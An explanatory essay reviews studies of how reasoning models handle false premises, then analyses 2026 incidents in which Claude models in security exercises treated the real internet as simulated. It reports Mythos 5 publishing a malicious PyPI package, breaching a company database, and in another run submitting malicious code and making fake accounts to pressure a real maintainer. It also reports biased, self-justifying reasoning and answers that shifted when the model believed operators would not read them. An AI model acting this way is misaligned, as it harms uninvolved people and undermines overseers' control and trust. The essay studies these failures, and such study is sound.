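A model that says nothing about a flaw may still be able to find it. To measure the difference, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, planted errors in 1,200 mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level. Sometimes they inserted a statement that contradicted another, or a false inference from several statements together. In other problems they supplied a partial solution with a mistake in it and asked the model to continue, or followed a faulty solution with a different question. Each of 15 models saw every flawed problem twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. These are the detection rates for nine of them:

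| Model | Type | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | ordinary | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | reasoning | 35.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | ordinary | 20.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | reasoning | 26.8% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 11.0% | 57.4% |
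| o4-mini | reasoning | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 38.2% | 77.9% |

OpenAI's o4-mini reported 4.0% of the errors on its own and 74.2% when told to look for them. This was the widest gap of the 15 models, but all of them did much better with the instruction. The remaining models were GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and the 30B version of Qwen3 with thinking on and off.

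Turning on Qwen3's thinking raised its unprompted error detection by about 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model's size. DeepSeek-R1, however, reported only half as many errors as DeepSeek-V3. Prompted detection rates barely changed in any of these pairs. Reasoning seems to have affected how often a model reported an error unprompted much more than how often it could find one when asked.

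The length of the answers supports this reading. On the easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens when the problem was sound and 2,590 when it contained an error the model hadn't been told about. When the model was instructed to look for errors, that second average fell to 1,014. Apparently the model found the error with little work and used most of the extra text to decide how to handle it.

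One problem given to DeepSeek-R1 states that Mariah used a quarter of a skein of yarn, that a skein is 364 yards long, and that she used 182 yards. A quarter of 364 is 91, so the statements conflict. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 identified the conflict, checked the question repeatedly, and considered whether the fraction was a red herring or the text had a misprint. It finally ignored the fraction and answered 364 yards for Mariah and her grandmother together. Ignoring the 182-yard figure instead would have given 273, but DeepSeek-R1 did not tell the user that the problem contradicted itself.

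Li and colleagues did not add the warning to sound problems, so their prompted rates don't measure how often a warned model would wrongly find fault with one. This matters for anyone who wants to use such prompts as a safeguard.

Reasoning was more useful when the error was hard to find. Direct contradictions were the easiest errors to find, and DeepSeek-V3 reported more than 55% of them unprompted. The models did worst when they had to continue a faulty solution. The leading reasoning models outperformed the leading ordinary ones on that task and on the one with a distracting follow-up question. This fits the optimistic expectation, although overall detection still fell as the mathematics got harder.

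*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite extreme, with 150 questions that people can deal with almost at once. Some refer to documents that don't exist, and 50 lack the information needed for an answer. Without instructions on how to handle such questions, GPT-4o handled 42% of those 50 correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode 12%, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini none. With instructions, the rates rose to 98%, 82%, 20% and 2%. The other four models were smaller ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and none exceeded 6% without instructions. These scores count only what a model managed within 1,000 tokens, so they are better evidence that models wasted effort than that they failed to notice the flaw. A reasoning model that reached the right conclusion after 1,500 tokens got no credit.

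Reasoning models were much better than ordinary models at noticing a contradiction in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026). The experiment gave 16 freely downloadable models a chain of rules in the form "if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂", told them that X₀ held, and asked whether the last item in the chain was true. In some trials, an extra statement denied X₂, which the rules had already implied, and a model had to reply "Indeterminate" to pass. The best of the seven ordinary models passed 0.3% of these trials, while the nine reasoning models passed between 7.5% and 72.5%. All seven ordinary models had followed chains of 128 rules without error when nothing contradicted them, so they could apply the rules but rarely noticed that the premises could not all be true.

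The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. Ordinary models could output at most 128 tokens, while reasoning models could output thousands. The prompt did not explain that "Indeterminate" was the right label for a contradiction. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so a model could validly derive "True". The most closely matched models were two versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B, which scored 0% and 7.5%.

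### False beliefs in the question

Outside mathematics, the false premise is often something the user believes. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition. The first level is neutral and asks about the claim, the second hints that the user believes it, and the third assumes that supporting evidence exists. The fourth requests an article supporting the claim, and the fifth and strongest demands one with citations.

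They tested the December 2025 versions of six models: GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 8B and 32B, GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They ran each model with reasoning on, and again with reasoning off or at its minimum. Reasoning raised overall accuracy for all six models, by 2 to 11 percentage points, and also improved their accuracy on false claims alone. But even with reasoning on, the models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false claims across the five strengths, and between 37% and 70% at the strongest.

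Some of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to disagree. When Qwen3 8B reasoned, its score rose from 54.7% to 67.2% on false claims but fell from 76.8% to 69.8% on true ones. Reasoning also made most models more decisive, which is a drawback when the evidence is mixed. On claims where the right response was neutral, GPT-OSS 20B dropped from 25.7% to 7.9%.

The figure of 37% to 70% also needs careful interpretation, because at that strength the user has told the model to write a supportive article. A model can fail by following that instruction even if it would have called the claim false when asked directly. It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether a model missed the false claim or recognized it and wrote the article anyway.

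Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them the model voiced uncertainty in its reasoning. In 43% it presented the evidence selectively, left out contrary facts or misrepresented them, and in about 12% it invented evidence, almost always in response to the two strongest kinds of query. Because the sample contained only failures, the 57% doesn't measure how often doubt leads a model to the right answer. In a large minority of these failures the model expressed no doubt, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had almost always noticed when a school problem was missing a number. A false health claim is harder to spot than a missing number because nothing in its wording marks it as false.

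### Longer reasoning in the same model

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of the training that produced it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) instead compares different lengths of reasoning within each model. The researchers assigned reasoning budgets, and they also collected five answers to the same question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The nine models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

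In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statistics or computer code, and must answer how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning. As it reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% on questions with statistics and to about 80% on questions with code. When the question included five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70% on its shortest answers and 30% on its longest.

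Nothing in these questions is false, but Gema and colleagues found that the models tried to use all the information they had, as if every detail must matter. That assumption is an unstated premise about the task, and it is usually sensible.

A variant of the task is closer to a case of reasoning from a wrong premise. It gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the models' responses compared the problem to the birthday paradox and tried to apply its solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the question contained more distractions, apparently because they made the resemblance to the paradox less obvious.

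In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor in the data, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress. Showing it examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

The finding that longer answers are worse does not by itself show that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when the question is hard or when it is already confused. The same caution applies to *Medmarks*, a suite of medical tests from 2026, which found that reasoning models tend to write more on questions they get wrong, and to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, which reports that accuracy often rises with length and then falls. Tests that assign the model a reasoning budget address this problem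 better, and their results were more mixed. Opus 4 still got worse at counting fruit, but DeepSeek-R1's steep decline disappeared and o3 improved on the version with computer code. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did no harm.

Kirichenko and colleagues applied the budget method to unanswerable questions. They cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it respond. With more reasoning, it answered more of the solvable questions correctly, but it declined the unsolvable ones about as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. DeepSeek-R1 Distill showed the same trend, while o1's results were mixed. Extra reasoning did not generally improve the models' judgement about whether to answer, even when it improved their answers.

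### Why a model answers anyway

When a reasoning model answers a question instead of objecting to its false premise, the most likely cause is training that rewards answers. Developers often train these models on problems with known solutions, where a program compares the model's final answer with the solution and rewards a match. Suppose a match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A model that is 90% sure a question has no answer still has a higher expected score if it guesses, because only a guess can match the solution.

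The incentive changes if the training set includes flawed questions and gives credit for identifying them. Let s be the model's probability that the question is flawed, and c its chance of a correct answer if the question is sound. It then does better by objecting whenever

s > c(1 − s), or equivalently s > c / (1 + c)

With c at 0.8, the model should object once it puts the chance of a flaw above about 44%.

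Kirichenko and colleagues compared copies of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers released after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, the model got better at declining to answer as it learned from written examples and from people's preferences between answers, then got worse after the final stage, which rewarded correct solutions. One exception was questions with missing context, where it started getting worse earlier, when it learned from the written examples.

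A model can also learn the habit from another model. Fan and colleagues trained a small ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the formulas with undefined variables. Its rate of spotting deleted numbers in school problems fell from 34.0% to 5.2%, and its responses to those problems became about nine times as long. DeepSeek-R1 had objected to only 6% of the formulas, so most of the 50 examples presumably showed it trying to answer a question that had no answer.

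Training only on solvable questions may do harm even apart from the reward, because every example suggests that the next problem will be solvable too. When the model meets a contradiction, it will look for a misprint, a trick or a hidden meaning, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the yarn. It resembles a Bayesian agent whose list of hypotheses omits the truth, in that "the question is broken" gets so little weight that the least bad of the other explanations wins. This is only an analogy, and Li and colleagues likewise offer their explanation, that training data assume correct premises, as an untested possibility.

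On questions of fact, Sathyanathan and colleagues observed that their models recalled supporting evidence and built on it, whether the claim was true or false. If a model treats a user's confident claim as a request for agreement, it will recall facts that support the claim. Four true facts can then make the claim look well supported, even if the model could have recalled ten against it. More reasoning of this kind adds support without testing the claim. In mathematics, an error may lead to an impossible result that makes the model backtrack, but an unsupported health claim seldom leads to anything so obviously impossible.

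### Grounds for optimism

Much of the unfavorable evidence comes from comparing models with different training. When researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, it usually helped. Unprompted detection rose in all three sizes of Qwen3 that Li and colleagues tested, and accuracy on false claims rose in all six models in the presupposition study. The gains were modest, but they count against the idea that reasoning only builds on a flaw. The losses in the *AbstentionBench* pairs may therefore come more from the training than from the extra text, although the budget experiment with s1.1 suggests that length can also do some harm.

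With a one-line warning, the 15 models in the premise-critique study found between 53.5% and 77.9% of the planted errors. This is also encouraging, because the models already have much of the ability and developers may only need to train them to use it without being asked. But even the best model missed more than a fifth of the errors after a warning.

Results from some newer models suggest that such training works. Arena, a site that compares AI models, published results in 2026 from BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions written in real professional jargon. Peter Gostev, who created the benchmark, tested more than 80 models, many at several levels of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, compared with 43% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. The open model Qwen 3.5 clearly rejected 78%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 48% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. More reasoning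 did not reliably help, and in several model families it lowered the score. The Claude models' lead seems to come from how Anthropic trained them rather than from how long they think.

The benchmark may overstate that lead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of its three judges, and the judges agreed only about 80% of the time. The scoring also fails a model that recognises the nonsense but tries to help anyway. Ashita Orbis's *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* reports that about 6% of the responses marked as accepting the nonsense explicitly show that the model noticed it. That is too few to close a gap of more than 40 points.

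Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the most recent commercial models in any of these experiments, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Islam and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested only models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. We therefore still don't know how often the leading models of late 2026 point out, without being asked, that a question rests on a false premise.

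## How a false premise survives contrary evidence

An agent receives new evidence every time it acts, so it should have many more chances to discover that a premise is false than a model answering a single question. In four incidents in 2026, Claude models had such chances for ten hours or more at a stretch but made little use of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tries to explain why.

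All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model must retrieve hidden data, the flag, from a target built for the test. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

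Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption about some outside machines. Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model of about the same ability wrongly concluded that the internet itself was a simulation.

### Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company's network, which it correctly assumed was simulated. About 30 actions in, it found credentials that happened to open a route to the real internet. It continued to assume that everything beyond the company's network was simulated too.

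According to a document in the exercise, one of the fictional company's users would periodically install a particular package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Nobody had registered a package under that name, so Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious one and wait for the simulated user to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and most email providers required a phone number. The model spent well over a thousand actions trying many email providers, looking for a phone number and looking for cryptocurrency to pay for one, until it found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

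Mythos 5 published the package around action 1,400, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically scan new packages. One scanner leaked its owner's credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out after 1,881 actions, while the model was preparing another package.

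Mythos 5 nearly recognised early on that it was using the real internet. At action 81, it noticed bot protection on PyPI's registration page and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it said that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and was not acceptable, and then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. According to the July account, it decided this partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged.

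Both reasons probably depended on a further, unstated premise that the world still looked as it did when the model's training data ended. The model interpreted each new discovery to fit what it already believed, and did not systematically test whether the internet was real. It described a collection of real internet domains as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and when the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

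### The research model

The research model did test its premise. Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had configured the target machine to run for only 24 hours. The model worked as intended for about 480 actions, until the machine shut down. While looking for the missing target, it reached the public internet and used roughly 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether that internet was real.

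The model found evidence both for and against being on the real internet. One security certificate exactly matched the publicly known fingerprint of a genuine authority. But a well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a real round trip. It concluded that the exercise was running inside a "HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the internet, set in the future.

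The model then scanned the addresses around its old target and found machines that belonged to unrelated organisations. It briefly considered whether they were on the public internet, but decided that they were targets for other competitors in the exercise. It tried to get into several, succeeded with one and downloaded files from it. Around action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

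That ending was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of making it back off, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

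The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of the replays of its deliberation. More testing can correct a false premise only if the tester interprets the results fairly, and direct evidence shows how both models interpreted theirs.

### The same evidence read in isolation

Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the outputs that the original model had received during the session, one at a time and without the rest of the session. Each instance judged whether the output was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The researchers compared these judgements with the original model's chain of thought, and did the same for the research model's period of deliberation.

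| | Mythos 5, whole session | Research model, while deliberating |
|---|---|---|
| Judged real when shown alone | 79% | 66% |
| Labelled real during the session | 1% | 31% |
| Labelled simulated during the session | 72% | 38% |
| Labelled ambiguous during the session | not given | 24% |
| No stance during the session | 27% | 7% |

For Mythos 5, the 1% is three cases in the entire session. The research model's labels were less lopsided, but if every observation had equal weight, they would still favour a simulation by 38 to 31, while the isolated judgements would favour the real internet by at least 66 to 34.

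Gaps or errors in Mythos 5's knowledge of certificates or the date do not explain the difference between the two sets of readings, because separate instances of the model produced them with the same knowledge.

The method of measurement explains a little, because the separate instances had to answer a question that the original model only sometimes raised for itself. But even among the outputs on which Mythos 5 took a stance, it labelled fewer than 2% as real. The difference between 1% and 31% is less informative, because the research model's figure covers only the stretch in which it was debating the question.

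The separate instances also lacked the context, and some context should change how a reasoner interprets evidence. Designers of security exercises often copy realistic details, so someone who knows this can reasonably treat a convincing login page as neutral evidence. Mythos 5 tended to treat signs of the real internet as signs of a simulation, which is much harder to justify.

Applying Bayes' rule to the 79% also requires knowing how often the same instances label outputs from a simulated network "real". If that rate were 26%, each "real" verdict would multiply the odds that the internet is real rather than simulated by about 3. If it were 70%, each verdict would multiply those odds by only about 1.1.

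### The simulation hypothesis in numbers

A factor of three is modest, but it adds up quickly. Let S be the hypothesis that the internet in front of the agent is simulated. Suppose the agent trusts its instructions so much that it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of S, and then makes ten independent observations, each three times as likely if the internet is real. Every observation divides the odds by three:

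odds of S = 99 / 3¹⁰ = 99 / 59,049 ≈ 0.0017

This leaves S with a probability of about 0.2%. The real internet becomes the more likely hypothesis at the fifth observation. An agent that treats every observation as neutral never changes the odds, so it still gives S a probability of 99% after any number of observations.

An agent can reach the second result without noticing any mistake by letting the meaning of S change. At the start, "simulated" means something like a sealed network of a few machines, perhaps with some imitation websites. After a run of surprises, it means a complete replica of the internet. A perfect replica would produce exactly the same observations as the real internet, so no observation can favor the real internet over the replica. But that doesn't justify giving the replica hypothesis the 99% probability that the agent gave the simpler one.

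Suppose the initial 99% is split between an ordinary simulation and a full replica. The ten observations are still three times as likely on the real internet as in an ordinary simulation, but they are equally likely in a replica.

| Share of S that the agent first gives to a full replica | Probability of S after ten observations |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
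| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| all of it | 99% |

The evidence rules out the ordinary simulation in every row except the last, where the agent never considered it. The replica and the real internet remain, with the same relative odds as before the agent observed anything. This also accounts for the dependence between most real observations. A designer who has copied one website perfectly has probably copied others, so the tenth convincing website is weaker evidence than the first.

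Mythos 5 therefore needed to estimate how likely anyone was to build such a good replica for a single exercise. A few copied websites would not be unusual, but the environment it encountered included payment processors, a long list of email providers, and security companies that installed its package unprompted. The instructions were good evidence that the network was sealed, but they were also evidence against a replica of the whole internet, since a designer who wants a model to work offline has no need to give it one.

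Probability theory also supplies a check on whether an agent is treating a test as a test. If E is one possible result, then

P(S) = P(S | E) P(E) + P(S | not E) P(not E)

The probability of a hypothesis before a test is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result. So if finding a piece of evidence would raise the probability that a model is in a simulation, failing to find it must lower that probability. The research model took a suspiciously fast reply as a sign of a simulation, which was reasonable. But when a service behaved just as the real one would, the model took that as a sign of a faithful replica. Neither result is evidence of a simulation if the model would count both as support, because it could then have predicted its conclusion before it ran the test.

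### Saving a hypothesis by adjusting something else

Philosophers of science have studied for over a century how a premise can survive contrary evidence. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments. When the prediction fails, the experimenter must choose whether to give up the hypothesis or one of these assumptions. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all of a person's beliefs in 1951, arguing that a person can keep any belief despite contrary evidence by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs.

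Mythos 5 had a hypothesis, that its environment was simulated, and an auxiliary assumption about how much the designers would bother to simulate. Each time the environment turned out to be richer than expected, it raised its estimate of the designers' effort. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of some evidence E under S is an average over the possible auxiliary assumptions A:

P(E | S) = Σ P(E | S, A) P(A | S)

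An agent can always find an extra assumption A that makes contrary evidence E unsurprising under its premise S. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of E given both S and A by the probability of A given S, so an unlikely A does little to reconcile S with E. Mythos 5 in effect used the first probability and left out the second.

Adjusting an auxiliary assumption is often the right thing to do. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Astronomers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without one. The two adjustments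 had the same logic, and both were reasonable because astronomers could look for the proposed planet and find out if Le Verrier was wrong.

A simulation hypothesis can meet this standard too. An agent could say in advance which things no designer would plausibly have copied, such as an obscure local newspaper's archive or an outside company's reaction to its package, and agree to give up the hypothesis if it found them. The security scanners were this kind of evidence, but by then Mythos 5 had broadened its idea of the simulation so much that they fit it as well as any other evidence would.

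### How the belief hardened

Mythos 5 held its premise more firmly at some points than at others. Anthropic paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that said they might was highest, at about 88%, just after the model had committed itself to publishing the package. It stayed around 60% until about action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and later dropped almost to zero. It was still near zero when the model published the package and the scanners installed it.

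During the steepest part of this decline, the model was dealing with real email providers. By then it had done more on the assumption that it was in a simulation, even though nothing in the record suggests that evidence for one was accumulating.

Two of the sudden changes in the curve came after compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary because the session has outgrown the amount of text the model can take in. The share of answers acknowledging real effects fell to near zero after the first compaction, around action 870. After the second, around action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%. The summaries could explain these changes better than new evidence does, because they determine which doubts remain in the text the model can see.

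A separate incident shows how a summary can carry a false premise forward. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the summary passed on in that session used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and parts of the real environment. The model had earlier had to argue for its guess that these were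 simulated, but the summary presented that guess as part of the task description.

Anthropic suspected that the model also kept going simply because it was already under way. To test this, the researchers returned to points near the harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. They varied the number of the model's own turns between this reminder and the point where it had to choose its next action.

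| Turns after the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| no reminder | 0% |

A single turn of the model's own activity undid much of the reminder's effect. Anthropic saw the same pattern with the research model and Opus 4.7. It calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects the effect also influenced how the models interpreted evidence.

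That last step is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The reminder was an instruction about scope and contained no information about whether the internet was real, so the experiment measured how long an instruction holds rather than how long a belief lasts. In the delayed versions, the transcript also misleadingly showed the model reading the reminder and carrying on regardless for up to three turns, and the model may have followed that precedent.

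Other signs of momentum in the model's beliefs are weak. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers given immediately after a dangerous action and in 17% of those given after a harmless one. This is the direction one would expect if the model were justifying what it had just done, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

### Honest error and biased reasoning

This evidence leaves open whether the models were biased or merely mistaken, because their situation was misleading. In July, Anthropic called their belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable and considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning, but added that telling Claude it had no internet access may have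 led it to question whether what it saw was real. In September, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning had been biased and said it should not have relied on Claude's writing to make such strong claims in July about what Claude believed.

An honest reasoner with bad information will make mistakes, but they should not all favour the same side. It should hold welcome and unwelcome evidence to the same standard, and its answers should not depend on who will read them. A biased reasoner, which reads evidence selectively to support a course it has already chosen, should fail some of these tests.

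In the UK incident, the institute's system prompt introduced the exercise as a competition but did not say that the internet was off or that anything on it was simulated. Mythos 5 supplied that premise itself. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it and other models, at the corresponding point in the session, whether the maintainer was a real person. They found 15 types of argument in the answers that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in about 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the designers. But human programmers routinely use such assistants, and the file is just as likely to appear in their projects. Another argument, in about a third of responses, was that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer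 was the solution.

All 15 types of invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real, but they knew this was the right answer, so they may have been quicker to spot bad arguments for the wrong one. Mythos 5 also produced more of these invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them.

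Järviniemi and colleagues rewrote the summary with 16 clarifications, many indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They then ran 25 simulated continuations of the attack and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model called the maintainer simulated more often. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged what the observations in each run supported, without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. The observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six, and favoured a link in only one. When the evidence is weak, an honest reasoner's belief may change slowly or not at all, but it should not keep moving against the evidence.

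When the same researchers told models to investigate the maintainer before answering, Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was real, while the other models did in most runs. Because the investigation took place in a simulated environment, it is unclear what a fair-minded investigator would have concluded, but all the models faced the same difficulty.

Mythos 5's answers were also slightly inconsistent. When Anthropic presented its question about real-world harm as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13%, although the evidence about the internet was the same in both cases.

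The research model looks more like a mixture of error and bias. It took its question seriously, and some of its clues did suggest a simulation. When Anthropic later told it that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away the other evidence, it accepted at least part of the criticism in every answer and all of it in 60%. In 28% of answers it also reversed its conclusion and said the environment was real. These concessions are weaker evidence than they appear, because Anthropic's question stated the accusation and a compliant model might accept it even if it were false.

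The model's bias may have been partly in when it stopped searching. In one set of replays, Anthropic showed it only unambiguous signs that the internet was real. The model interpreted them correctly and left the real targets alone, but in every replay it then began to look for other targets that might be simulated. Suppose such a model has a 20% chance of misjudging each real target as simulated, and that it moves on after each correct judgement but attacks as soon as it makes a wrong one. After ten targets, the chance that it has attacked at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Even if the model tried to judge every target correctly, its search would still tend to end in the same mistake.

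Bias does not imply deliberate deception. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. It also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short, plain-language descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, these descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive. The same method gave no general indication that the research model privately doubted its simulation theory while deliberating.

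The evidence of bias in Mythos 5 is fairly strong, but it comes from few sessions. Anthropic analyzed only one run in depth, and the UK study concentrates on one other. For most of the percentages, other language models classified thousands of pieces of text, and people checked only some of their decisions. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the reminder experiment, than in any single rate. The replays also start partway through a session, so the model inherits earlier steps that it might not have taken again.

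Newer models seem less likely to keep the false premise. Anthropic asked nine models whether the systems involved were real, at the point just before the decisive steps in each of the two sessions. Claude Mythos 5.1 answered that they were in about 65% of its responses for the Mythos 5 session and 79% for the research model's session, the highest rates of the nine. The rates for Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from about 0% to 22%. However, Mythos 5.1 was judging another model's work and had no course of action of its own to defend.

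## Whether the false premise causes the harmful action

Mythos 5's biased reading of the evidence helps explain why it kept believing it was in a simulation, but not why it published the malicious package. The model may have acted because of that belief, even if it reached the belief through bad reasoning. Or it may have committed to the attack first and then adopted whatever belief made the attack acceptable.

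### Two accounts of the same behaviour

On the mistaken-belief account, a system attacks a company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise, and would stop if it learned otherwise. On the justification account, the system is committed to finishing its task and sees the attack as a way to do so. It concludes that the company is part of the exercise because that conclusion permits the attack.

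If a false premise causes a harmful action, correcting the premise prevents the action. But a system that was looking for a justification will go ahead without one or find another. Its developers would have to make it pursue its task less single-mindedly, or rely on safeguards that work whatever it believes.

Transcripts alone can't show whether the false belief led to the attack (the mistaken-belief account) or the decision to attack led to the belief (the justification account). Suppose a system calls its target fake in 60 of 100 runs and attacks in exactly those 60. Both accounts fit this pattern. If researchers then convince the system in every run that the target is real, the mistaken-belief account predicts no attacks, while the justification account predicts up to 60.

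Mixed cases are possible. A system might need an acceptable reason before it attacks, and be good at finding one. If it lost its reason, it would stop, as an honestly mistaken system would, but then it would look for a new reason or a new target. Researchers therefore have to watch what the system does after it stops.

In July 2026 Anthropic attributed its own incidents to the models' mistaken beliefs, relying mainly on what the models wrote in their chains of thought. In September it weakened that claim and described Mythos 5's actions as "consistent with the model knowing" that it was on the real internet. Much of the new evidence came from resampling experiments, in which researchers edited the recorded sessions to change what the model had read and then let it continue.

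### Changing the evidence for Mythos 5

The researchers returned to two early points in Mythos 5's session. At action 58 the model was exploring the infrastructure it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point they altered the latest output or added a new one, so that details such as certificates suggested either real systems or a simulation. The model then took five more turns.

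At action 67, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of replays that included signs of a real system, compared with about 11% of those that didn't. With or without those signs, it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of replays. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of replays in every version, and the evidence had no significant effect. In one replay, the model wrote "proceeding regardless" after observing that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation.

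This result supports the justification account less strongly than it appears to, because the model can say that a target "might" be real while still believing that it probably isn't. At the end of the replays, Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. With both points pooled, the model acknowledged this in 17% of answers after signs of a real system, 10% after no change, and 3% after signs of a simulation. The error bars are wide, and those for the two higher figures overlap. The added evidence seems to have changed what Mythos 5 mentioned much more than what it concluded, so a defender of the mistaken-belief account can reply that the belief hardly changed.

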